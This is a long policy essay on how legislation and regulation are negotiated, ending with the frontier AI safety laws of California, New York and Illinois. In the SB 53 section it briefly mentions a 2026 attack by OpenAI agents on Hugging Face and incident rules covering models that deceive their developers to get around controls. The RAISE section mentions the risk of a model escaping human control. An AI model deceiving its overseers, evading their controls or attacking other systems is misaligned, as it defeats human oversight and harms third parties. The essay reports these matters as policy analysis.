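Anyone can comment on a proposed rule, but companies can afford to send more comments, meet officials more often and threaten expensive lawsuits. Much of the bargaining also happens in private. In a survey by Kerwin, nearly three-quarters of interest groups reported frequent informal contact with agency staff both before and after the agency proposed a rule that affected them.

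Environmental and industry groups both filed comments on only 53 percent of the 36 significant hazardous waste rules that the EPA issued between 1988 and 1991. Coglianese takes this as a sign that the agency often prevented conflict. It could also mean that environmental groups lacked the staff to respond. A committee that includes them at least ensures that somebody hears their objections before the agency settles on a draft, although the time it takes may keep them from working on several other rules.

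### From agencies to legislatures

When an agency negotiates a rule, a statute has already set the goal. One of the EPA's negotiated rules covered the underground injection of hazardous waste. A court sent back the part on salt domes, mines and caves because the EPA had not found that its standards there met the statute's requirements. The statute protected people who lived near such sites whether or not any negotiator cared about them. The equivalent in the earlier worked example would be a law that set a minimum level of precaution before industry and the consumer group began negotiating. Parties who negotiate a statute can bargain that minimum away, because legislators can change the goal itself.

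An agency can also write the rule alone if the talks fail. In 1991 the EPA proposed that a coal-fired power plant near the Grand Canyon cut its sulfur emissions by 70 percent. The plant's owners thought this too expensive, and environmental groups wanted 90 percent, so both had a reason to look for something better. They settled in two months on a 90 percent cut, averaged over a full year instead of the three-hour periods that the environmental groups had wanted. Irrigation districts that bought the plant's electricity sued anyway. When talks in Congress fail, the law usually stays as it is, which gives more power to whoever likes the current law. The jukebox operators had that advantage until Celler threatened them.

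Agreement among private groups does not ensure that Congress will act on it. In the late 1970s, environmental groups and industry agreed on several hundred proposals about coal in a project that became a model for negotiated rulemaking. Most of the proposals were never enacted.

People whom the negotiators overlook have more chances to object to a regulation than to a statute. They can comment on the draft regulation, appeal to the White House or sue, as the tanker-truck companies did. A group harmed by a statute usually has to persuade Congress to amend it. The extra chances to object make agreements on regulations fragile, but Coglianese suggests that it may be good if deals between interest groups are hard to preserve.

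Frontier AI legislation fits Harter's conditions poorly. It affects a great many people, the disagreement over how much risk to accept is partly about fundamental values, and Congress faces no fixed deadline. Narrower questions fit better, such as how an outside evaluator should get access to a model and what the developer must tell the evaluator. Congress could decide which risks developers must reduce, then have an agency negotiate those details under a deadline. The agency would have the power to write the rule alone if the talks failed. The European Union followed a roughly similar order, passing its AI Act and then having a code of practice drafted under it. An American version would probably need to pay for smaller groups to take part, since few AI safety organizations could spend half their resources on one rule.

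## Why do some bargained statutes last, and is lasting a sign of success?

The appliance law of 1987 and the copyright acts of 1976 and 1998 are all still in force, but their survival alone doesn't recommend the way Congress made them. A statute can last in the sense that its text stays in force, that each party keeps receiving what the others promised, or that the law keeps serving the purpose Congress had for it. Three laws from the 1990s lasted in some of these senses but not in others.

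### The Audio Home Recording Act

In the late 1980s, electronics companies wanted to sell digital tape recorders to Americans without being sued over what buyers did with them. Record companies, music publishers and songwriters objected, because digital copies, and even copies of those copies, sound as good as the original. The two sides negotiated a settlement, which Congress enacted as the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Manufacturers would pay a royalty on each digital audio recorder and build in a copy-control system that let owners copy an original recording but not copy the copies. In return, copyright owners could not sue consumers for copying music for their own use.

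In 1998 Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, a portable player the size of a cassette that held about an hour of music in MP3 files loaded from the user's computer. It had no copy control and Diamond paid no royalty, so the record companies' trade association sued to stop its sale. The trial judge refused to block the Rio but thought the act covered it. In June 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the act did not cover the Rio.

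The case depended on a chain of definitions, which Judge O'Scannlain (1999) worked through in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*. The act's duties apply only to a "digital audio recording device", meaning a machine whose recording function is mainly for copying "digital musical recordings". These are objects, such as compact discs, that contain only sounds and material incidental to them. The Rio copied music from a hard drive, which is not a digital musical recording because it also contains word processors and other programs. A machine that copies only from hard drives is therefore not a digital audio recording device. Computers also fall outside the definition, because copying music is not their primary purpose.

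The trial judge had worried that this reading would make the act ineffective, since any manufacturer could avoid it by passing music through a computer. O'Scannlain accepted that it might, but wrote that "the Act seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole". The Senate committee had written in its report that a typical personal computer would not count. So the exclusion of computers was part of the deal, although the negotiators can hardly have expected people to keep their record collections on them. A later court applied the same reasoning to hard drives in cars. It rejected an argument that a section of the drive holding only music should count separately, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *I'm in Love with My Car and the Digital Audio Recording Device*.

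The act is still law, and no party has broken the bargain. Consumers kept their protection for home copying, which O'Scannlain considered the act's main purpose. But the record companies' half of the bargain now covers only a few kinds of machine that hardly anyone buys. That may be partly why the act has survived, since nobody would gain much by repealing it.

### The Telecommunications Act

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 involved much more money. After the government broke up AT&T's telephone monopoly in the 1980s, the regional "Baby Bells" ran local service but could not sell most long-distance calls. They pressed Congress for years to lift this restriction. Blair Levin and Adam Thierer, who both took part, recall the deal in *Beyond Preemption*, a conversation published by the venture capital firm a16z. The Baby Bells could enter long distance and video in exchange for giving competitors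 access to their local networks, including the "last mile" of wire into people's homes. Each company had to complete a 14-point checklist before it could sell long distance to its local customers.

The act left a lot undecided. Levin, then at the FCC, says a senator told the agency's chairman that Congress had put in everything one side wanted and then everything the other side wanted. The FCC needed 110 rulemakings to carry out the act. It read ambiguous passages in favor of new competitors because it feared the Baby Bells would otherwise dominate every market.

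The Baby Bells fought these rules in court. In 1999 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power over prices but told it to reconsider which parts of their networks the Baby Bells had to share. In 2004 an appeals court struck down central parts of the FCC's revised rules. The agency then stopped requiring the Baby Bells to lease the package of lines and switches that competitors used to serve households. In 2005 it also ended the requirement that telephone companies sell broadband lines to rival internet providers. By then the Baby Bells had permission to sell long distance throughout their territories.

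Mergers removed many of the competitors. SBC, one of the Baby Bells, bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name. Verizon, which two other Baby Bells had helped form, bought MCI soon afterwards. AT&T and MCI had been the two largest long-distance companies and major users of the right to lease local lines. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) says that "scale won" over the thirty years since the act.

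Once the Baby Bells could sell long distance, they had what they wanted, but their competitors still needed access to the local networks every day. The Baby Bells had good reason to make that access slow and expensive. The FCC could penalize a company that stopped complying with the checklist, but the checklist required less after the court rulings.

The act was meant to promote competition, and it did more for competition than its central bargain did. Mobile and cable companies eventually gave customers alternatives, mostly without leasing the Baby Bells' lines. Levin and Thierer both think the national framework worked on balance. Levin gives much of the credit to two mostly overlooked FCC decisions that limited what local telephone companies could charge for connecting mobile calls and dial-up internet sessions. He is judging his own agency's work, but his explanation doesn't depend on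 the central bargain having succeeded.

### Section 230

Section 230, which gives online services immunity for what their users post, is part of the same 1996 statute. In 1995 a New York court had treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts, partly because it removed offensive ones. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden proposed a short amendment to reverse this, and the House adopted it by 420 votes to 4. Copyright owners won an exclusion, but industry otherwise bargained little because few companies yet had much at stake.

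A law can last without a bargain behind it. The amendment to the 1996 act took almost no bargaining and has lasted thirty years, with one significant exception, for sex trafficking, added in 2018. That is longer than the part of the act that took years to negotiate, which lasted no more than about a decade.

Critics think Section 230 has lasted too long. Carson (2025), in *A New Section 230*, argues that it let social media companies profit from harmful content and that Congress has been unable to fix it because an industry now depends on it. He expects the same to happen if Congress shields AI companies from state laws. Carson runs an advocacy group that opposes such a shield. Many people, by contrast, credit Section 230 with making the modern internet possible. But both sides can agree that the companies it protected grew large enough to defend it.

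### What predicts whether a law lasts

A law changes who is organized and what they want, which then affects the law's own future. Political scientists call this policy feedback. In *Reforms at Risk*, Eric Patashnik followed six kinds of reform meant to benefit the general public, including tax reform, farm subsidies and airline deregulation. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, reports that most of them eroded, often without repeal. In those cases, Congress left the reform on the books but "smothered" it with later laws that defeated its purpose.

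Airline deregulation lasted. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had kept new airlines out. Some of the carriers that had gained most from regulation went bankrupt, while new airlines and investments in new route systems depended on the reform. By contrast, the Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many loopholes but did not change how Congress wrote tax bills, and the loopholes came back.

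Broad agreement at the start does not guarantee that a law will last either. In 1988 Congress voted overwhelmingly to add prescription drug coverage to Medicare, the health program for older Americans, and to charge richer beneficiaries up to $800 for it. Patashnik and Zelizer's *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013) recounts how opponents falsely claimed that every older person would pay the maximum. Congress repealed the law about a year after passing it.

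These are selected cases, and Patashnik and Zelizer repeat a warning that researchers have tended to study feedback where it appeared. Larger studies partly avoid this problem. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that major laws last longer without amendment when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, and when the House and Senate are ideologically close. They later found that less divisive and less complex laws also last longer.

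These findings have opposite implications for stakeholder bargains. Winning over opponents with linked concessions makes a law less divisive but more complicated. The Telecommunications Act passed the Senate 91 to 5, but it was very complicated and was enacted under divided government, with a Republican Congress and a Democratic president. Maltzman and Shipan found that laws passed under divided government are also more likely to end up in court, as this one did.

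Amendments can also rescue a law. Under the original Social Security Act, taxes began in 1937 but monthly pensions would not have begun until 1942, so the program had few defenders. Congress changed the start of pensions to 1940 and extended them to more people, which helped make the program almost untouchable.

*The roots of legislative durability*, a dissertation covering all 268,935 provisions of federal law passed between 1789 and 2012, argues more directly that compromise makes laws last. Its evidence is about procedure. The most durable provisions went through long deliberation and usually several committees, and the House tended to consider durable laws under rules that allowed floor amendments. Stakeholder bargains, such as the 1998 copyright act, often go through long deliberation without being open to floor amendments.

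Repeal follows a different pattern from amendment. Jordan Ragusa tracked landmark laws enacted from 1951 to 2006 and recorded when Congress repealed at least one provision of each. In LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010), he reports that the risk of repeal rises for about ten years after enactment and then declines. The risk is 25 percent lower when the parties later share control of government, and 20 percent lower when the party that enacted the law still holds at least one chamber. He also found that laws passed under divided government are more durable in the long run, the opposite of what Maltzman and Shipan found for amendments. Both findings could be right, because a law that both parties helped write may need frequent amendment while giving neither party much reason to repeal it.

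Complete reversals of major laws are rare. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, counted 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012. In their estimates of how long laws survive, repeal was most likely when a united majority had just returned from a long time out of power. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in party unity raised the probability of repeal by an estimated 208 percent for the Republicans who took over Congress in 1995.

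In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa says that he and Birkhead found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they are defective. If bad laws are not much more likely to be repealed than good ones, a law's survival is weak evidence that it works.

### The bargains that failed

All of these studies start with laws that passed, so they leave out negotiations that failed. Suppose ten industries try to negotiate a statute, four succeed, and three of the four laws last for decades. Someone deciding whether to start a negotiation should care more about the 30 percent of attempts that produced a lasting law than about the 75 percent of enacted laws that lasted.

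The famous cases alone make bargaining look more reliable than it is, because failed attempts leave few traces and are hard to count. The telecommunications bill nearly passed in 1994, and if it had then failed for good, few people outside the industry would remember it. The 2010 appliance agreement and most of the coal proposals of the 1970s did fail. A fair test would list negotiations when they began, follow them all, and compare the results with those on similar problems that Congress tackled without a bargain.

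### Ways to keep a bargain open

If a bad bargain can last as long as a good one, it may be wise to include a way to revise the law. A sunset clause forces the legislature to decide again whether to keep it. Periodic reauthorization is usually milder, because a program that Congress approves for a fixed number of years can often continue after that if Congress keeps funding it.

Scheduled review requires an agency or Congress to reconsider a rule by a certain date. If nobody does, the old rule normally stays. This is a serious weakness, as the late appliance reviews showed. Reviews of the copyright exemptions, due every three years, have kept to schedule better, perhaps because the exemptions expire and their users have to request them again.

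Delegated updating lets an agency change a law's details without a new statute. The Audio Home Recording Act might have benefited from this, since no agency had the power to extend its definition to a device like the Rio MP3 player. But an agency with this power can also undo the bargain, as the FCC partly did with the Telecommunications Act.

All of these tools have a drawback. Maltzman and Shipan point out that a law is worth much less to the groups that negotiated it if it doesn't last, and that companies will not invest in complying with a law they expect Congress to change. A developer will therefore concede less for three years of preemption than for permanent preemption.

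### Who gains when a provision is about to expire

Expiry helps the side that would be content to let the provision end. In the earlier example, industry and a consumer group agreed on a fraud rule of strictness 4, and industry got protection from other laws. If that protection expires without renewal while the duties continue, industry still bears its cost of 4 and expects new state laws to cost it another 3. The group keeps its benefit of 4 and expects 1 more from the state laws. Compared with that outcome, renewing the deal at strictness s gains industry 7 − s and the group s − 5. Nash's solution is then s = 6, so the group gets a stricter rule than the original because industry's protection expired and its duties did not.

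If instead the duties expire and the protection is permanent, industry keeps the protection without any duties unless the law is renewed, so it will refuse any s above 0. If everything expires together, both sides return to their original positions and agree on 4 again, unless their circumstances have changed.

Dean Ball's proposed AI trade combines permanent federal duties with a three-year bar on some state laws. It would favor safety advocates at renewal, because the duties would remain if the bar expired. The three-year preemption proposal in Congress would do the same only if its duties outlast the preemption. In both cases, the advantage depends on states being ready to act. Congress can also avoid a real renegotiation by passing a short extension inside a larger bill, as it did with the chemical program's fees in September 2026.

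### Why this matters more for AI

Less than seven years after the Audio Home Recording Act passed, the Rio showed how little the law covered. Frontier AI could outgrow a definition based on training compute even sooner. If developers learn to get the same abilities from less training compute, or from more computation while the model is running, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. Ragusa's work suggests that Congress is most likely to repeal parts of a law around its tenth year, which could be several generations of models too late.

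By then the law will also have defenders. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, urge analysts to ask before enactment whether a policy will strengthen or undermine its own political support. Permanent protection from state law would give developers something to defend, as Section 230 did for online platforms. Requiring third-party evaluation would create companies whose income depended on the requirement. That could help a safety law survive. Patashnik and Zelizer note that laws with widely spread benefits often last because they pay somebody to provide a service. But evaluators might also defend an outdated test because they were good at selling it.

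A statute could require an agency to review the threshold every year or two, and suspend preemption if the agency missed the deadline. Companies that wanted to keep preemption would then have a reason to press for the review, but also for a weak threshold. Congress could forbid the agency to weaken the threshold, as it did for appliance standards, but the agency then couldn't exempt models that had turned out to be harmless.

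## How were the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois negotiated?

California, New York and Illinois now have frontier AI laws that share most of their definitions and much of their wording, but the bills behind them were less alike. California's legislature first passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and New York's passed one that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk. Neither provision became law. Illinois then required an annual audit by an outside firm, which the other two states had considered and dropped.

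### SB 1047 and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million, plus some expensive modified versions of them. *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of Wiener's next bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also describes SB 1047 in detail.

Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the whole system down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. An outside auditor would have checked compliance. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have set standards for the auditors and updated the definition of a covered model. Companies that rent out computing clusters would have had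 to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

If a violation led to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of what the developer had spent on computing power to train the model, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the maximum would be $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a repeat.

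Much of the industry fought the bill, but Anthropic asked for amendments and got some. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have thought the bill too burdensome at the time. European lawmakers had never seriously considered including mandatory shutdown or duties on computing providers in their own AI Act.

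In his September 2024 veto message, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill picked out models by size. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill took no account of whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

The law he signed a year later still selects models by computing power. Its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it has fewer duties for some developers that SB 1047 would have covered fully. One defense of this approach is that a law that mostly requires disclosure does less damage if it covers the wrong models. But the duties changed far more than the coverage did, which suggests that the duties had been the bigger obstacle.

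### What the working group recommended

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the working group that Newsom commissioned after the veto.

In its June 2025 report, the group mainly recommended that developers publish how they assess and reduce the risks of their models. It cited the tobacco companies, which had concealed their knowledge that smoking caused lung cancer. The group also wanted independent experts to evaluate models so the public would not have to rely on the developers' own accounts.

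The group proposed requiring developers to report incidents and allowing users to report them. It also noted that existing whistleblower laws mostly protect employees who report a violation of the law. A company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, so an employee who reported this might have no protection.

The group was wary of fixed thresholds and advised lawmakers to provide a way to update the numbers and even replace the measures. It cautioned in particular against thresholds based on developer size, because small companies can build influential and risky models. It gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

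By July 2025 Wiener's new bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice. It included independent audits starting in 2030 and let the state's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered.

### How SB 53 shrank

The Assembly privacy committee approved that version 10 to 0. Its supporters had narrowed the bill considerably to address opponents' concerns by the time it came back for a hearing on September 11, and the committee's staff listed the changes.

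The revised bill dropped the audits. It also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the bill's coverage and instead had the state's technology department send the legislature annual recommendations. The revenue threshold for the main duties rose from $100 million to $500 million. Smaller companies had to publish only basic facts about a model, a change made partly at the tech industry's request, according to Politico reporting cited in Gizmodo's *California lawmakers once again challenge Newsom's tech ties with AI bill*. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, so the law does not protect outside testers whom a developer hires to probe a model.

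The definition of a reportable incident also became much narrower. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, now counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* contrasts this with New York's bill at the time, which required a report even if serious harm was only possible.

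The wording matters for events such as the 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If an attack like that injured nobody and did less than a billion dollars of damage, it would be reportable in California only if a model deceived its own developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to bring out such behavior would not count.

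The opponents did not drop their opposition in return. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, thanked Wiener for the changes and asked for more. They wanted 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and a clear statement that developers were not responsible for models that unrelated companies had modified. They also quoted the working group's warning about size thresholds and argued that the bill ignored small developers of dangerous models. Their argument had merit, although the higher revenue threshold was one of the concessions to industry.

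SB 53 therefore does not quite fit the pattern of the copyright bargains. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Unions, children's groups and AI safety organizations supported it. Legislators conceded a lot to the trade associations but never got their agreement, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill, as Project Liberty recounts. The most important negotiators were probably the sponsors and the governor, who had already vetoed one bill. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, calls it the end of "a tumultuous year of negotiations".

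### Why Anthropic endorsed it

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, three days after the last major amendments. Anthropic (2025) said it would prefer a federal law, but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on one. It liked that the bill relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. It also pointed out that the bill would formalize practices that it and several competitors already followed.

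Its most interesting argument was that competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety work and disclosures as models become more powerful. A law requiring every developer to disclose would remove the advantage of being the first to stop.

This argument is reasonable, and it implies that SB 53 would burden Anthropic very little. The endorsement is therefore better evidence that the law could prevent backsliding than that it would make the most careful developers safer. A large developer can face a penalty for failing to follow its own framework, but it can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

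Anthropic asked for a stronger law in some respects, though it did not ask for audits. It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests, warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, and thought regulators should be able to update the rules. The legislature had just removed the attorney general's power to do something similar.

### New York's second negotiation

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. It was shorter and stricter than SB 53. A large developer had to write and publish a safety protocol, put appropriate safeguards in place and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It could not release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first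 violation and $30 million for later ones. An early draft also required outside audits, which CSIS says met fierce opposition.

New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature passes an agreed set of changes, called a chapter amendment. This lets a governor negotiate with the bill's sponsors, who face a veto if they can't reach a deal. Governor Kathy Hochul had six months to negotiate over the RAISE Act, and from late September both sides had California's new law, SB 53, as a ready-made alternative. The agreed version of RAISE, which she signed in December, followed SB 53 closely.

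The new version dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The old version had covered developers based on how much they spent on training. It also covered cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. This was probably because DeepSeek had released such a model in January 2025. The new version used California's revenue threshold of $500 million and did not mention distillation. CSIS thinks the sponsors may have realized that naming one technique would miss small, powerful models built in other ways.

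Some changes strengthened the bill. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50, and the final text added the risk that a model escapes human control. New York kept its 72-hour deadline, shorter than California's 15 days. It also set up an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

The release ban was still the most important provision in the bill, because it was the only one that would have let the state object to a particular model. Without it, a developer can comply with the law by publishing a framework that permits the release of a dangerous model and then following it. Opponents of such bans can answer that, without an accepted test for these risks, a court would have to decide what was unreasonable after something had gone wrong.

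| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as signed | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Covered developers** | Training above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, plus some costly modified models | Training above 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million revenue | Training above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, plus some distilled models | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
| **Safety framework** | Required before training | Required and published | Required and published before release | Required and published | Required and published from 2028 |
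| **Third-party evaluation** | Annual compliance audit | Optional; developer discloses any use | None | Optional; developer discloses any use | Annual compliance audit from 2028 |
| **Shutdown capability** | Required | None | None | None | None |
| **Limits on release** | No release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | No release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | None based on risk | None based on risk |
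| **Incident reporting** | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of training compute cost; 30% for repeats | $1 million per violation | $10 million; $30 million for repeats | $1 million; $3 million for repeats | $3 million per violation |

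It is hard to tell how many companies the current thresholds cover. CSIS cites the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked only three models above 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. That count is probably too low, because developers seldom publish how much computing power they use. The Illinois act also counts the computation used to modify a model after its original training run, and this computation has become a larger part of the total.

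### How Illinois kept the audit

Illinois legislators had at least two models for a frontier AI bill. The summary of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* reads much like SB 53 and does not mention audits. State Representative Daniel Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* included audits and rules to protect children who use chatbots.

The bill that passed, SB 315, dated from January 2025. Senators replaced its whole text with a floor amendment, as Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* records, and approved it on May 21, 2026. The House, where Didech sponsored the bill, passed it six days later.

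*Illinois Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Accountability Bill* (Schweikert, 2026) explains how the audit requirement survived. TechNet objected that private firms would have to make highly subjective judgments about safety without national standards. Didech replied that legislators had looked into whether anyone could do the audits, had found both small specialist firms and large international accounting firms, and were "comfortable keeping it in the bill".

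Anthropic, the Secure AI Project, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency all raised concerns about the bill. Amendments then specified who could act as an auditor, what an audit had to include and how auditors would protect confidential information. Legislators also postponed its effective date from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue under it. The Illinois concessions were about how the audit would work, whereas California had dropped the audit requirement as one of its concessions to opponents.

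OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315 throughout. OpenAI had also backed a separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have limited developers' liability. The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz funds, opposed the bill. Build American AI, part of a political operation backed by both OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, announced its support only after the bill had passed.

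Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill on July 6. He complained that Congress and the president should have passed something similar, but that many of them were captive to special interests (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

### What the auditors will check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result of the audit. The auditor must employ or contract with people who understand the safety of frontier models.

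The developer must show the auditor unredacted versions of its published documents and any other material the audit reasonably needs. The developer may require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and restrict what they copy. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, describes any material deviations, and assesses whether the developer has put senior people in charge and given them enough authority. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

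The Illinois act requires a compliance audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI* identifies as the first such requirement in the United States. The audit should make it harder for a company to claim that it follows a framework it ignores. But the act does not require the auditor to test a model or to judge whether the developer's limits on risk are low enough.

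The penalties are also small relative to the companies' revenue. Anthropic's revenue passed an annual rate of $47 billion in May 2026, according to Transformer. At that rate, it takes in $3 million, the maximum penalty for one violation, in about 34 minutes. A bad audit might still hurt the company more than the penalty would, through lost customers or political trouble.

Two other provisions give companies some of the uniformity they wanted. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the act reserves AI regulation to the state, so Chicago cannot add its own rules. California had also barred local regulation of frontier models. The Illinois act also lets a developer comply by following a federal standard if that standard is at least roughly as demanding and includes equivalent audits.

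### Massachusetts divides the developers

OpenAI and Anthropic have not agreed on the next step. A Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, largely followed SB 53 and left outside evaluation optional. In July 2026 the state Senate put AI rules into a much larger bill authorizing borrowing for economic development, which it passed just after midnight on July 24 (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026). An amendment adopted during the debate required large developers to publish risk reports and added independent verification, according to the Senate's summary in Will Brownsberger's *Economic Development Bill*.

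The Senate version of the Massachusetts bill would require developers to hire independent evaluators to assess their models for catastrophic risks every four months. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* relays a report from The Information that Anthropic, Encode and the Secure AI Project support this, while OpenAI and Google oppose it. OpenAI wrote to legislators in August suggesting they consider an annual audit like Illinois's, and warned against fragmented oversight across the country.

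The House had already passed its own economic development bill, so a conference committee had to reconcile the two. The AI provisions were still in that committee in early September. Massachusetts legislators normally finished such work by July 31, but new rules let them vote on conference bills after that date (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*). The change removes one source of pressure to settle. The AI rules may also depend on disputes about quite different parts of the package, such as a controversial change to the state's tax rebates.

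The evaluations would go well beyond the Illinois audit, because someone outside the company would have to assess how dangerous the model itself is. They would also happen three times as often. Developers that already work closely with outside evaluators would find this easier, so the split may partly reflect how much each company would have to change.

### Did only the modest bills succeed?

CSIS's finding that strict bills failed while those mirroring industry practice passed rests on few cases. Of the six state bills it compared, only SB 1047 had clearly failed. Michigan's and Massachusetts's were still pending, and New York's had succeeded after losing some of its strictest parts.

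The finding holds up better for individual provisions. A shutdown requirement reached one governor and limits on releasing dangerous models reached two, but neither became law. Versions of SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 included audits, which survived only in SB 315.

The California legislature passed SB 1047 and the New York legislature passed RAISE with strict limits on release in both, but the governors refused those limits. In SB 53 the California legislature removed the audits itself, but it was writing for a governor who had rejected the previous bill. The failures of the strict provisions are therefore better evidence of what these two governors would accept than of what state legislators will support. Both governors lead states where the technology or finance industries are very important, and a different governor might have signed either bill.

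Colorado's AI act of 2024 went back into negotiation after Governor Jared Polis signed it. The act dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters, so it was not a frontier AI law. Polis had reservations about the act and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. Businesses and consumer groups could not agree on how, and in a special session in August 2025 legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026. In May 2026, before the act took effect, they replaced it with a narrower law that mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system influences an important decision about them. This supports CSIS's conclusion. It is also a warning for Illinois, where audits do not start until 2028, because a long delay gives opponents time to reopen a law.

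The Illinois law is still the hardest to reconcile with the claim that successful laws mirror industry practice, because it requires annual compliance audits by independent firms, which, unlike safety frameworks, were not already standard. Transformer infers from the two companies' endorsements that they did not expect the law to be onerous. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the audits were already industry practice.

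The Illinois vote also shows that "industry" is too broad a category. TechNet and the Andreessen Horowitz group opposed the audit and lost, just as the trade associations had failed to stop SB 53. Both laws had public support from at least one leading developer, so legislators could point to a company that would have to comply and was willing to. Such support may not be necessary, since SB 1047 and RAISE both passed their legislatures without much of it, but it probably made the governors' decisions easier.

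### Did the early laws limit the later ones?

Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which backed all three enacted laws, thinks each one strengthens safety advocates' position in the next negotiation. There is a good economic reason to agree with him, because once a developer has written a framework for California, a second state that requires the same framework adds little to its costs. Illinois legislators could copy most of the existing text and argue only about the audit. If another state now copies the audit, that will also add little to developers' costs, because a developer can probably use much of the same work in both states.

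Later laws also combined the stronger parts of earlier ones. SB 315 took its framework and most of its definitions from California and its 72-hour reporting deadline from New York, although CSIS's comparison lists that deadline as 15 days. SB 315's maximum penalty is three times California's. If legislators had held out for SB 1047 in 2024, later legislatures might have had no common text to build on.

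But events in the spring of 2026 could explain the Illinois audit requirement just as well as the earlier laws do. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities, and even the Trump administration briefly considered reviewing the most capable models before release. The Illinois legislature voted in May. Concern about AI had risen so much that the requirement might have passed without California's example, though there is no way to test this.

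States that copy an earlier law also copy the concessions made in negotiating it. Illinois adopted California's narrow definition of an incident, so developers there don't have to report the theft of a model's weights unless someone gets hurt. None of the three laws restored the shutdown requirement, the limits on release or the penalties that rise with the cost of the model. The early bargains seem to have made it easier to add ways to check what developers do, but not to add limits on what they may release.

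OpenAI's letter to Massachusetts fits both views. OpenAI had supported audits in Illinois and was now offering them to a second state, which is more than SB 53's supporters could get in 2025. It was also using the Illinois law as a reason not to go further. If the conference committee replaces the four-monthly evaluations with an annual audit, the Illinois bargain will have limited what Massachusetts requires within a few months of the Illinois bill becoming law.

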